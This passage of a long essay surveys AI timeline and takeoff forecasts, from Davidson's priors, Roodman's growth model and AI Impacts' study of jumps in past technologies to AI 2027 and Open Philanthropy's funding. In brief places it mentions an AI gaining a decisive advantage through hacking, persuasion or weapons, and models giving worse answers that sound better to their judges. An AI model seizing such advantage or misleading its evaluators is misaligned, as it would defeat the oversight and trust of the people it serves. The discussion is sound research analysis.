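The trouble is that the same rule would have given AGI a 50% chance in the first year of research and a 91% chance within ten years. Davidson therefore changed the imaginary observations. Suppose you begin with *v* successes among *vN* observations, so the chance on the first trial is 1/*N*. After *n* real failures you still have *v* successes, but now among *vN* + *n* observations. The chance on the next trial is:

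*v* / (*vN* + *n*) = 1 / (*N* + *n*/*v*)

Davidson preferred to set *v* at 1. The chance of another failure is then (*N* + *n* − 1) / (*N* + *n*). When you multiply these chances over the next *m* years, everything cancels except the first numerator and the last denominator:

chance of no AGI in *m* more years = (*N* + *n* − 1) / (*N* + *n* + *m* − 1)

His central guess for *N* was 300. With 64 failures and 16 years to go, the chance of no AGI is 363/379, or 95.8%, which leaves a 4.2% chance of AGI by 2036. That chance is 8.9% if *N* is 100 and 1.5% if *N* is 1,000.

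The 64 years of failure only lower the yearly chance from 1/300 to 1/364, so the result depends almost entirely on the first guess. Davidson based that guess on four comparisons, and he considered all the resulting arguments fairly weak. He thought the most relevant comparison was with ambitious goals that scientific fields had achieved. His 11 examples took a median of 75 years, but they included only successes, so he made a conservative estimate of 1/300. He had the best data on famous mathematical conjectures, of which mathematicians solve about one in 170 each year, but he thought these had the least in common with AGI.

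He also tried counting trials by researchers' work or by compute instead of by years. Both were growing fast, so more trials would fit into the years before 2036, and his central estimates rose to 8% for researchers' work and 15% for compute. He then combined the three versions and added a 10% initial weight on AGI being impossible. This gave a probability of about 8% for AGI by 2036, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%.

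One commenter on *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* called the method useless because nobody can say what a "first trial" of AGI would be. Davidson had two partial answers, though neither helps with choosing *N*. If you choose *N* to give, say, a 10% chance of success within 20 years, whether a trial lasts a month or a year makes almost no difference. He also tested models in which researchers must complete several steps in order, and after a few decades these models gave yearly chances of success within a factor of two of his.

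The method deliberately leaves out evidence about how close AI is to AGI, so Davidson offered the result as a starting point to revise. It supports Cotra's forecast less than he suggested a few months later, when he called her figures of about 50% by 2050 and 80% by 2100 broadly consistent with plausible starting points of this kind. Her 15% for 2036 falls within his range, but for 2100 his central estimate was 20% and his high estimate was 35%, both less than half of hers.

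### Twelve thousand years of world output

*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) studies estimates of gross world product, the value of everything the world economy produces in a year, from 10,000 BCE to 2019. The series starts at $1.6 billion, or 4 million people times a subsistence income of $400 a year, and ends at $73.6 trillion. Most people lived near subsistence until 1800, so the early figures mostly reflect rough estimates of population.

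Over this period the economy has tended to grow faster as it has become larger. Roodman built his model around a simple equation for this pattern, in which *y* is world output:

growth rate = *s* × *yᴮ*

Growth is steady if *B* is zero and speeds up as output rises if *B* is above zero. Roodman's technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), put *B* at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. At that value, each doubling of output multiplies the growth rate by about 1.46, so the next doubling takes only 68% as long. If one doubling takes ten years, the next takes 6.8 years and the one after that 4.7. Infinitely many doublings then fit into about 32 years, so output becomes infinite by a definite date, which never happens under steady growth.

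Roodman added random shocks to the equation, partly hoping that output could then avoid reaching infinity. The shocks greatly changed the timing in his simulated histories. In one, output exploded before 3000 BCE, while in others it still had not exploded by 5000 CE. But when he started from the output of 2019, the chance that it would never explode was about 1 in 10⁶⁹. The median date of the explosion was 2047, give or take 16 years.

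The equation is closer to standard economics than it looks. Economists usually get steady growth by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate, whatever happens to the economy. Roodman showed what happens if people can also invest in technology. An economy with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology might produce one unit of output. If people double all four inputs over a generation, output rises to four, because doubling the first three doubles output and doubling technology doubles it again. In the next generation they can invest four times as much, adding four units of each input instead of one, which raises each input from two units to six. Tripling all four inputs multiplies output by nine, to 36.

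The model still misses some large changes. When Roodman fitted it only to data up to 1700, output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of its predictions. Output was also surprisingly high in 1870 and 1913, and since 1990 it has been lower than the model predicts. On a smooth curve with *B* at 0.55 that reaches infinity in 2047, output grows at about 6.5% a year in 2019. Real output doubled between 2000 and 2019, growing about 3.7% a year.

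A similar forecast from 1960 has already failed. The cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted an accelerating curve to world population that reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026, but population growth peaked in 1968 and has since halved. A commenter on a forum copy of *Modeling the Human Trajectory* argued that models of early growth normally fit the past and then stop working, as the population models did when richer people stopped having more children. Roodman accepted that the slowdown in output might be permanent, but thought this was hard to distinguish from a century-long pause.

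He concluded that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest, and that it might boom or collapse. He thought AI was the most plausible cause of a boom, though he didn't expect infinite output. When he added natural resources that the economy uses up, the explosion in his simulation turned into a crash.

### The case for and against 30% growth

Cotra defined transformative AI partly by growth of 20% to 30% a year. A reliable economic forecast of 3% growth until 2100 would therefore have ruled out her forecast. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) examined whether economics provides such a forecast. He defined explosive growth as more than 30% a year, at which world output doubles in under three years.

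Davidson's main argument explains both the long acceleration in growth that Roodman described and the steady growth since. Until about 1880, more ideas led to more output, which fed more people, who had more ideas. Then families in richer countries began having fewer children, so extra output no longer led to more people. In *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, Davidson pointed out that such models imply growth should have stopped accelerating around then, as it did. If AI could do the work of researchers and other workers, extra output could pay for more AI systems, which would produce more ideas and restart the loop.

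Davidson's second argument uses models that economists built to explain recent steady growth. In these models, a firm that keeps buying machines eventually runs out of people to operate them, so each new machine adds less. That limit disappears if machines can replace the workers. For example, if an economy invests 20% of its output and each dollar of capital produces 50 cents of output a year, then capital and output both grow by 10% a year, ignoring wear and tear. If better technology raises the 50 cents to a dollar, growth rises to 20%, and further improvements raise it again.

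His third argument doesn't depend on any particular theory. World growth first exceeded 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. The growth rate has risen tenfold before, and 120 years of steady growth is too short a period to rule out another such rise.

The evidence on the other side is more recent and of better quality. Income per person in the richest countries has grown at about 2% a year for 150 years, and growth may now be slowing. In the most comprehensive survey Davidson found, every expert thought it at least 90% likely that growth in income per person would average less than 5% a year until 2100. He gave the survey limited weight because it showed the experts growth data only for the 20th century and didn't cover unlikely outcomes or mention advanced AI.

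He also considered several objections to the mechanism:

- No part of the economy shows signs of explosive growth yet.
- Ideas are getting harder to find, so more research may not bring faster progress.
- A few tasks that AI can't do could hold back everything else.

Davidson found some of these objections partly convincing and concluded that explosive growth by 2100 was "plausible but far from certain". He thought stagnation was also highly plausible, because slower population growth will probably slow growth in the number of researchers. Open Philanthropy points readers to an appendix with reviews by economists, including Davidson's exchanges with those who were sceptical.

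This conclusion is well supported but modest. The case for explosive growth depends on AI that can replace people in nearly all production and research, and economic history can't show whether anyone will build it. The report answers people who dismiss Cotra's forecast because 30% growth sounds absurd, but it gives them no reason to think her dates are right.

### Jumps in past technologies

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) measured how often technology advances in sudden jumps, which none of this work by Open Philanthropy's staff did. Its researchers extended a technology's past trend and calculated how many years early each advance came. In one of their examples, a measure stands at 600 and has been rising by two a year. Five years later, an invention takes it to 800. That is 100 years of progress at the earlier rate in five years,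 so the jump counts as 95 years.

The researchers examined 38 trends in about 21 areas. They called a jump of 10 to 100 years "moderate" and a bigger one "large". They called a jump "robust" if the earlier trend was clear enough for the new result to stand out.

| Kind of jump | Number found | Trends with at least one, out of 38 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years or more | 88 | 20 |
| 100 years or more | 39 | 15 |
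| 10 years or more, robust | 20 | 16 |
| 100 years or more, robust | 14 | 12 |

Ten events, including the invention of nuclear weapons, caused the 14 large, robust jumps. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from roughly half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, a jump equal to some 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate.

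The researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so the table gives a rough upper limit on how common jumps are in technology generally. Even so, Grace wrote in *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020) that large jumps were more common than she had thought, though still not very common.

Neither the study's main page nor Grace's post lists a funder, so it is unclear from them whether Open Philanthropy paid for the work. The study's origins were not especially gradualist. According to Discover, researchers from MIRI and the University of California, Berkeley, founded AI Impacts, which offered the public $50 to $500 for strong examples of jumps.

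### Whether past technologies are a fair comparison

Gradualists take a base rate from this study and argue that if jumps are uncommon in other technologies, AI probably won't jump either. Davidson started from this base rate when he estimated a 6% chance of a sudden jump to AGI.

Some details of the study support him. Large, robust jumps accounted for only about 14% of total progress. Jumps were most common in features such as the size of a ship, which is rarely the main purpose of building one. The 16 trends in such features averaged 4.6 jumps each. Six trends that measured roughly what a product was for averaged 0.3, and none of those jumps was large. If developers aim directly at useful AI, its progress should look more like these six. The study's two AI trends, in chess and image recognition, had no jumps of ten years or more, although the image recognition trend was very short.

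Critics can reply that the study compares AI with the wrong technologies. Yudkowsky's scenario depends on AI that designs its own successor, which ships, bridges and explosives can't do. This is a good reason to doubt that the base rate applies to AI that improves itself, but it doesn't show that jumps are more likely.

The choice of trend line also affects what counts as a jump. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship launched in the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a steeper, accelerating curve that fits the earlier data better. A commenter on *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* objected to people picking a measure and a time window to fit a story. He was arguing with someone who thought nuclear weapons looked less sudden once you counted the work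 of producing enough uranium and plutonium.

Grace's account of the first non-stop transatlantic flight, in 1919, shows how steady progress can produce a jump. Aeroplanes had been getting faster and flying further for years, but they couldn't compete with ships for the Atlantic speed record until they could fly about 1,600 miles. By then they were about four times as fast. AI might likewise improve steadily at research yet have little effect until it can complete whole projects without help. Grace thought that people could have predicted some such jumps by watching both trends, so a sudden effect can be foreseeable.

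For AI, the ten-year minimum is the more serious limitation. If a laboratory made all the progress of Davidson's three-year takeoff in a week, it would be about three years ahead of the trend, and the study would not count that as even a moderate jump. The finding that AI trends had no ten-year jumps therefore does not rule out jumps that would leave people no time to react.

The study also gives little reason to expect a recovery after a jump. The rate of progress changed sharply in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those, at least one change coincided with a jump. Grace inferred that more fast progress often follows a jump, though she thought this needed checking.

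### Economic output as a measure of takeoff

Roodman's forecast, the explosive growth report and Christiano's definition of slow takeoff all use world output as their measure. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the AI Impacts study, argued against this in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020). He thought people trying to reduce the risks from AI should care most about the point after which they can no longer change the outcome. That point could come before output accelerates. For example, an AI system, or a group controlling one, might gain a decisive advantage through hacking, persuasion or new weapons, none of which requires the economy to double first.

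The best reply comes from Christiano's argument that slightly weaker AI comes first and is already very valuable, so output should rise before the danger peaks. Statisticians also already measure output across the whole economy, whereas AI capability has no agreed unit.

This reply works only if firms adopt new AI quickly. Davidson expected adoption to lag years behind AI's abilities, in which case much of the change would show up in output too late to serve as a warning. Kokotajlo therefore has the better argument about warning, although output remains a sensible measure of whether AI is transforming the economy. Davidson avoided much of this problem in 2023 when he measured takeoff mainly by what AI could do.

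### Which findings favour gradual takeoff

Roodman's model implies extremely fast change, but still a slow takeoff by Christiano's test. On the smooth curve that reaches infinity in 2047, output first doubles within four years between about 2034 and 2038, and first doubles within one year between about 2044 and 2045. Any value of *B* below 2 gives the same result. This isn't independent evidence for gradualism, because Roodman chose an equation in which growth rises smoothly with output. The industrial revolution is a reason for caution, because growth rose faster during that period than his model predicted.

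Davidson's explosive growth report makes very fast change more credible, but his arguments give little indication of whether growth would reach 30% a year over several decades or almost at once. His calculation from past failures to develop AGI is irrelevant to takeoff because it treats AGI as either existing or not.

Of these works, only the AI Impacts study has data that directly favour gradualism. Most of its 38 trends had no large jump clearly out of line with the past, even though the researchers looked for jumps. But 12 did, which is too many to dismiss a jump in AI on this evidence.

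## What later forecasting models kept and changed

Later models that reused Open Philanthropy's reports give different dates and takeoff lengths, so the reports do not seem to have fixed one answer in forecasters' minds. Some of the later dates are about 20 years earlier than Cotra's, and takeoff lasts anywhere from months to decades. The models are much more alike in how they represent progress.

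### Kokotajlo's version of Cotra's model

Kokotajlo was an early and enthusiastic user of Cotra's model. He compared it to the climate models that scientists use instead of extending a graph of past temperatures, and he thought everyone should base their timelines on some variation of it. But he thought Cotra had greatly overestimated the compute transformative AI would need.

Kokotajlo turned this disagreement into a thought experiment in *Fun with +12 OOMs (orders of magnitude) of Compute* (2021). He imagined that every computer became a trillion times faster in 2016, so that DeepMind could use 10³⁵ FLOP on a project like AlphaStar instead of 10²³. He then asked how likely it was that somebody would build transformative AI by the end of 2020. Cotra's median requirement with 2020 methods was roughly 10³⁵ FLOP, so her forecast implies a probability of about 50%.

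Kokotajlo's own answer was 90%, and he said it would have been 99% if he hadn't allowed for other people's opinions and for things he might have missed. He described five projects, each of which he thought would probably be enough. In one, developers train a brain-sized version of AlphaStar on the roughly 30,000 games in an online store, then on the text of the internet. In another, they build a language model with 10¹⁷ parameters and organise many copies into a bureaucracy that divides up tasks and checks its own work. In a third, they rerun evolution in a virtual world. Cotra's estimate for evolution was 10⁴¹ FLOP, so the developers would have to be a million times as efficient as nature. Kokotajlo thought this was plausible because they could breed directly for intelligence, much as people breed dogs.

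He estimated that someone who answered 80% should expect transformative AI around 2040 instead of 2050. He later recalled that changing the inputs he disagreed with in Cotra's spreadsheet gave him a median of about 2030. Lowering the compute requirement alone would produce that date only if the reduction were very large. In the earlier worked example, the largest training run anyone can afford in 2030 is equivalent to about 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, a millionth of Cotra's median. Faster growth in spending or better algorithms would make up some of the difference.

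The thought experiment relies on intuition, as Kokotajlo said, and can't show that any of the five projects would work, but it does show that people could use Cotra's framework without accepting her date. One critic saw this flexibility as a weakness. If the same model can give 2030 or 2050, he asked, why not admit that people start with an intuition and choose the inputs to fit it? Kokotajlo replied that experimenting with the model had changed his intuitions. He agreed that people tend to fit models to what they already believe, and said he used models partly to express and refine his own judgement.

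This argument was entirely about timelines, since Cotra's model has no input for the speed of takeoff.

### From buying compute to improving software

GATE, which Epoch AI released in 2025, resembles Davidson's 2023 model. The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's forecasting group, describes both in *AI Futures Model* (2025). Like Davidson, GATE's developers took Cotra's approach to the training requirement and added AI's contribution to research, which they modelled in much the same way. GATE gives 2034 as the date for AGI with its median inputs. Davidson's model gave 2040 with his original settings, but gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s with newer data on compute and algorithms.

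According to the AI Futures Project, the developers of these two models don't claim that the models accurately describe progress after AI has taken over all AI research. Davidson and Tom Houlden studied that period at Forethought, a research organisation, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* They considered how far AI could improve itself without any additional compute. In Cotra's model, developers mostly wait until they can afford a large enough training run, whereas in a software intelligence explosion they already have enough chips, and the outcome depends on how much each round of research improves the software.

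This is what *r* measures, the returns parameter from Davidson's 2023 model: the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles.

Once AI does all the research, each doubling of software efficiency takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much work as the previous one, but twice as many AI researchers share the work, so it takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year and that the number of chips stays fixed.

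| Returns, *r* | Length of each doubling relative to the previous one | Length of the fifth doubling | Total time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 16 years | 1,023 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 2 years | 25 years |
| 1 | 1 | 1 year | 10 years |
| 1.1 | 0.94 | 9 months | 7.7 years |
| 2 | 0.71 | 3 months | 3.3 years |

When *r* is below 1, software keeps improving, but its growth rate falls. With *r* at 0.8, efficiency doubles in the first year and grows by an average of 41% a year during the fifth doubling. When *r* is above 1, growth accelerates until something outside the equation stops it, such as the limit on how efficient an algorithm can be. Without such a limit, an *r* of 2 would produce infinitely many doublings within three and a half years.

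When *r* is below 1, software can't keep accelerating by itself, but it can still improve quickly if developers keep buying chips. Suppose *r* is 0.8 and the supply of chips for AI researchers grows by 22% a year, Davidson's guess for the world's chips. Research effort then grows because there are more chips and each chip runs more researchers. Software efficiency eventually settles into doubling about every ten months, if researchers don't get in one another's way and never have to wait for experiments.

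Davidson and Houlden estimated *r* mainly from how quickly the compute needed for a given level of performance has fallen. They then raised the estimate because better algorithms also make AI more capable with the same compute. They expressed the gains as an increase in the number of researchers working in parallel. The AI Futures Project considers this unit unnatural because it expects any explosion to come mainly from AI getting better at choosing what to research.

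### AI 2027 and the model that replaced it

Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and their colleagues published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In it, AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent within about a year. Lifland said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that the scenario's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when the team began writing, but that this median had moved later by publication. Most of the team still thought 2027 was one of the most likely years.

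The AI 2027 scenario came with several supporting forecasts. Cotra had worked out how much compute a rich developer could afford, whereas Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, looked at how many AI chips the supply chain could produce. AI 2027's *Research* page, which introduces these forecasts, projects that by 2027 developers will train AI with 1,000 times the compute used for GPT-4.

AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) estimates when a *superhuman coder* will arrive, an AI that can do any coding task the leading company's best engineer can do, but much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of its two methods extends a trend in *time horizons*, the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long those tasks take people. Neither method bases its estimate on the brain.

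AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* covers what happens after that. It estimates how long human researchers would take to get from each milestone to the next without AI's help, then shortens these times according to how much AI would speed up the research. For example, if people would need four years and AI makes progress ten times as fast at the start of the interval and 40 times as fast by the end, the interval lasts between about one and five months. Cotra reasoned the same way in 2022, when she imagined AI assistants cutting ten years of research to one. The forecast assumes no increase in training compute, so all the progress comes from software.

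In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced these models with a single one. The old timelines model, with median inputs and a time horizon trend that keeps accelerating, had predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027. The new model predicted December 2031. About two years of the delay came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before that point. Accounting for the compute that experiments need, projecting slower growth in compute and staff, and changing other inputs each added about a year.

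Two of these corrections brought the model closer to Davidson's. The old timelines model left out diminishing returns to software research, so if AI doubled the pace of research, software would improve twice as fast forever. The forecasters hadn't noticed this assumption. They had also counted only labour as an input to research, not compute for experiments. Davidson's model and GATE include both diminishing returns and experiment compute. So some of the gap between *AI 2027*'s dates and later ones came from leaving out factors that Open Philanthropy's model already included.

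The new model treats takeoff differently from both *AI 2027* and Davidson's 2023 model. In it, once AI writes all of a laboratory's code, better coding helps less and less because the laboratory has to wait for the compute to run its experiments. The laboratory can still get more from each experiment if AI improves at *research taste*, the skill of choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. Taste alone can accelerate progress if it improves quickly enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

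In the new model's median case, if research taste were the only thing improving, each doubling of AI's boost to research would take 20% longer than the one before. In *AI 2027*'s takeoff model, each doubling took about 70% as long as the one before. The doublings get shorter in 38% of the new model's simulations, and in 17% they shorten at least as sharply as in *AI 2027*. In the simple table above, the new median would correspond to an *r* of about 0.8 and the old one to about 2. This conversion is rough because the table counts doublings of software efficiency, while the forecasters counted doublings of the research boost. Most of the difference between the models comes from how quickly AI gains research taste as effective compute grows. For the new model, the group estimated this rate from how quickly AI had passed through the range of human ability on other measures.

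Takeoff can still be fast in the new model without an explosion from taste alone, because the supply of compute keeps growing. With Lifland's inputs, the model gives a 26% chance that AI will go from automating all coding to superintelligence in less than a year, and a 43% chance that it will do so in less than three years. The forecasters define superintelligence as AI whose lead over the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks is twice those people's lead over the median professional. Lifland raised the two probabilities to 30% and 60%. One of his main reasons was that the model leaves out AI's effect on chip research, chip production and the wider economy, all of which Davidson had tried to include.

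These figures are hard to compare with Davidson's three years, because he started counting when AI could do 20% of the cognitive work across the economy. He expected AI to automate AI research earlier than most other work. When he counted only research tasks, going from 20% to 100% took longer than on his main measure. Lifland starts later, when AI already does all of a laboratory's coding. The two could therefore give different durations while expecting much the same course of events.

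Early dates and fast takeoff tend to go together in the new model, as they did in Davidson's when he varied the difficulty of AGI. Among the simulations that produce a superhuman coder in 2027, 35% have a stronger explosion from research taste than *AI 2027*'s median, about twice the overall share. Some inputs determine how much AI helps with research both before and after that milestone, and the modellers also assumed that AI that learns coding quickly tends to gain research taste quickly. Kokotajlo wasn't sure the connection was real, because he thought that if AGI came late, so much compute would have accumulated that takeoff might be extremely fast.

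Corrections to the model in January 2026 moved its forecast date for a superhuman coder slightly later and made takeoff slightly slower. The following month METR, which measures the time horizons that the model relies on, published a simpler alternative with eight inputs instead of 33. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticizes the larger model because changing one input, which determines whether successive doublings of the time horizon get easier, can move the forecast date of fully automated coding from 2028 to 2049.

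The criticism is about timelines, but Kokotajlo trusted the model even less on takeoff. He thought disagreements about how to model takeoff mattered more than evidence about particular inputs. The AI Futures probabilities are therefore best read as considered opinions, with a model used to keep them consistent.

| Model | Shared with Open Philanthropy's reports | Main change | Takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
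| Kokotajlo's version of Cotra's model | Cotra's framework | Much lower compute requirement, with other inputs changed | Not modelled |
| GATE | Cotra's approach to the compute requirement and Davidson's research feedback | Epoch AI's own inputs, with AGI in 2034 | Not designed to describe progress well after AI automates all research |
| Davidson and Houlden | Davidson's returns parameter | Compute stays fixed while software improves | Speeds up if *r* is above 1 and fades if it is below 1 |
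| AI 2027 | Growing compute, AI that speeds up research, and a returns parameter | A trend in coding ability replaces the brain, and takeoff depends on software alone | About a year from superhuman coder to superintelligence |
| AI Futures Project's 2025 model | Effective compute, diminishing returns and research feedback | Research taste drives takeoff | Under a year with 30% probability and under three years with 60%, in Lifland's overall view |

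### How much Kokotajlo owes to Cotra

Kokotajlo has confirmed that he sees his work on short timelines as building on Cotra's. One person told him that his models obviously didn't build on hers and that it was strange to credit her. Yudkowsky said he couldn't imagine how anyone could build something sound on her report, and that he would probably reject an argument for short timelines that relied on it. Another participant thought Cotra's basic equation was fine and only her numbers were badly wrong, in which case it was natural to correct them.

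The AI Futures Project groups Cotra, Davidson and GATE with Moravec and Kurzweil because they all anchored the compute requirement to the brain. It puts its own model in a separate category because that model estimates the requirement from benchmark trends. But it acknowledges that its model, which still uses effective compute, follows the earlier ones in projecting the growth of training compute. So by 2025 Kokotajlo still accounted for progress as Cotra had, but no longer used the biological anchors that gave her report its name. His group's model of AI-driven research is closer to Davidson's work than to hers.

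A researcher who commented on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* still gave weight to what they called the "bio anchors lineage". They thought Cotra's dates were too late mainly because she left out how AI would speed up research before it became transformative. Davidson's report added this effect. Someone who worked on the engineering for that report replied that Davidson already had the basic model in a spreadsheet by December 2021. That was 15 months after Cotra released her draft, so Open Philanthropy's staff were revising the structure of her model well before *AI 2027*.

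### Continuity in the later models

In all these models, progress is continuous, though not necessarily slow. In *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander compared Davidson's forecast to the face of Mount Everest, which has no sudden steps but which you still wouldn't want to ski down. The *AI 2027* forecasters set how much AI speeds up research at each milestone and filled in the values between them, so research gets faster without a jump. In their newer model, the time horizon can rise towards infinity, but it passes through every intermediate length on the way. Kokotajlo suggested including a yearly chance that a new approach to AI would change the slope of the trend, but the model doesn't include one. Someone who expects an unforeseen method to produce a sudden jump can therefore object to it for the same reason as to Davidson's.

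The shared assumption of continuity is only weak evidence that Open Philanthropy influenced these forecasters. A forecast that extends a measured trend will usually be continuous unless someone adds a jump, and forecasters could extend METR's time horizon trend without relying on Cotra's work. AI that improves its own successors is also central to the later models. Yudkowsky had argued for a fast takeoff on those grounds in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, years before Open Philanthropy published its forecasts.

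## What grants, prizes and strategy statements show

Two of the critics' three claims are that Open Philanthropy had a house view and that this view influenced how it spent its money. These claims can be tested with grant records and strategy statements, but not with forecasting models. The records and statements are useful evidence only where someone who expected a gradual takeoff would have spent money differently from someone who expected a sudden jump.

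### What a gradualist would fund

If AI's abilities rise continuously, existing systems are early versions of the dangerous ones. A fault such as deceiving users should appear first in models too weak to do much harm, where researchers can study it and test fixes. Governments can set rules that tighten when tests reveal a new ability. Theory that must be finished before powerful systems exist becomes less attractive, because researchers will know more later and still have time to act.

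By contrast, someone who expects a jump has a reason to fund theory. If the first dangerous system is unlike anything before it, researchers may draw the wrong conclusions from experiments on earlier systems, and nobody will have time to learn from mistakes.

However, a funder could make any of the gradualist's choices for other reasons.

| Funding choice | Why a gradualist would make it | Who else might make it |
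|---|---|---|
| Experiments on existing models | Their faults foreshadow those of stronger systems | Someone who expects transformative AI soon, built with current methods |
| Tests of what models can do | Dangerous abilities appear in weaker form first | Someone who expects a jump and wants whatever warning is available |
| Policy that adjusts to evidence | Governments will have time to see the evidence and react | Someone who is unsure about takeoff, or thinks stricter rules can't pass |
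| Less theory prepared in advance | Later researchers will have better systems to study | Someone who thinks current theorists are making little progress |

Money for theory is the most useful test, since that is where the two views conflict most directly.

### The bet of 2016

In 2016, Karnofsky linked a spending priority to his forecast of a better than 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036. In a passage quoted in the comments on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, he wrote that AI risk would probably have been a focus area even if he hadn't believed this, but that the belief was important to the decision to "prioritize the cause as highly as we're planning to".

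The forecast therefore affected how much Open Philanthropy intended to do about AI more than whether it would do anything. Four years before Cotra's draft, Open Philanthropy was already acting on the possibility that AI would arrive early. It would have had less reason to hurry if it had planned only for its median date.

None of this required a view on takeoff. Yudkowsky could have accepted that there was at least a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and still expected the world to end within days of the breakthrough.

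In 2022, Karnofsky also planned for an early date in an essay on how people might align transformative AI if it came very soon. In Open Philanthropy's summary, he imagined an AI company that thinks it can build such a system within a year, then went through the company's possible strategies. A second essay from that year, on his hopes for alignment, fits more naturally with gradualism. One hope was that people could use some AI systems to critique and supervise others. That is easier if several systems have similar abilities than if one has leapt far ahead of the rest. He also hoped that limiting AI's capabilities might make it safe, which is useful only if AI can be valuable before it becomes dangerous.

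Both essays show how the head of the organisation thought about the problem, but neither is a record of a decision to spend money.

### MIRI and OpenAI

If the assumption of gradual takeoff influenced Open Philanthropy's grants, the effect should be clearest in its funding of MIRI. MIRI's founder was the leading advocate of the view that takeoff would be discontinuous, and its researchers worked on mathematical theory that they wanted to have ready before powerful AI existed.

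Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016, despite strong reservations about its research. According to one participant in the discussion of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, the grant write-up explained that Open Philanthropy could have chosen any amount from $500,000 to $1.5 million, but chose the lowest because of what a larger grant would signal. The participant also repeated what they called a rumour, that academics dismissed MIRI as cranks and Open Philanthropy feared for its own credibility.

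The signalling motive gives the critics some support, because it means Open Philanthropy considered how a grant would affect MIRI's standing as well as what the money would achieve. But it doesn't show that takeoff was the point of disagreement, since a funder could doubt the value of MIRI's mathematics, or worry about being associated with MIRI, whatever it thought about takeoff.

Open Philanthropy's grants to MIRI then grew from $500,000 a year to $1.25 million and then to nearly $4 million. In 2017 it gave $3.75 million over three years, after an outside machine learning researcher praised MIRI's work on assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. In 2020 it gave about $7.7 million over two years. This growth is hard to reconcile with the idea that Open Philanthropy was abandoning theory because it expected a gradual takeoff. But the 2020 grant came before Cotra released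 her draft, so these figures aren't evidence of whether the reports changed anything afterwards.

In 2017 Open Philanthropy committed $30 million to OpenAI over three years, 60 times its first grant to MIRI. It expected the main benefit to come from a partnership that would give it some influence over OpenAI's approach to safety, and Karnofsky joined the board. The size of the grant suggests that Open Philanthropy thought OpenAI might build transformative AI, but it is weak evidence of how fast Open Philanthropy expected takeoff to be. Someone who expected one laboratory to leap ahead of everyone else would have at least as much reason to want this influence as a gradualist who expected OpenAI's early systems to lead step by step to dangerous ones.

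### Work on existing models

The best evidence of gradualist thinking in Open Philanthropy's research funding comes from 2021. In March of that year, Cotra's essay *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* proposed that researchers practise aligning existing language models in areas where a model might know more than the person judging its answers, such as medical advice. In these areas, a model may have the relevant knowledge but give a worse answer that sounds better to the judge. Methods that prevent this in current models might help later, when AI knows more than people about nearly everything.

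One benefit she expected was a better situation in the run-up to superintelligence, when well-aligned AI could help with the remaining problems. This benefit requires a run-up. Her other reasons, including practical experience and the chance of discovering a lasting solution, depend less on the speed of takeoff.

In October 2021 Open Philanthropy invited proposals for alignment projects that worked with deep learning systems. It listed four subjects: measuring and forecasting risks, improving human feedback, understanding the inner workings of neural networks, and making AI truthful. Measuring and forecasting risks resembles the testing that someone who expects a gradual takeoff would fund, and improving human feedback is close to Cotra's proposal.

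Cotra's essay probably influenced the call, given the timing and the overlap in subject. A connection with her timelines report is more speculative. That report made it more credible that someone could build transformative AI by scaling up networks, which is a reason to study networks. But its claims about when and how AI might be built support the call without any assumption about takeoff.

The record on policy is even less informative. Open Philanthropy says that most of its AI money went to developing talent and to basic research rather than to advocacy for specific measures, and that the groups it funded often backed different or even opposite policies. That is consistent with either a funder waiting for evidence or one that simply hasn't made up its mind.

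Open Philanthropy also funded Epoch AI, which helped produce Davidson's takeoff report by writing the software for its model. Epoch AI's data on computing trends is most useful to people who think compute drives progress, so the funding made the compute-centred approach easier to use, including for forecasters such as Kokotajlo who reached much earlier dates.

### The AI Worldviews Contest

In 2023 Open Philanthropy offered money to people who could change its mind about AI. It took the idea from the Future Fund, a charity financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which had announced prizes of $15,000 to $1.5 million for work on its basic assumptions about AI. Then FTX went bankrupt, the fund's staff resigned, and Beckstead, one of them, wrote that the prizes would probably never be paid. Open Philanthropy (2022) announced its smaller contest partly so that people who had already started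 entries wouldn't have wasted their work.

The rules, published by Open Philanthropy (2023), asked entrants to address one of two questions:

1. What is the probability that somebody develops AGI by 1 January 2043?
2. If somebody develops AGI by 2070, what is the probability of an existential catastrophe because people lose control of it?

Neither question was about takeoff speed. An essay on takeoff could enter only by arguing that it affected one of the two answers.

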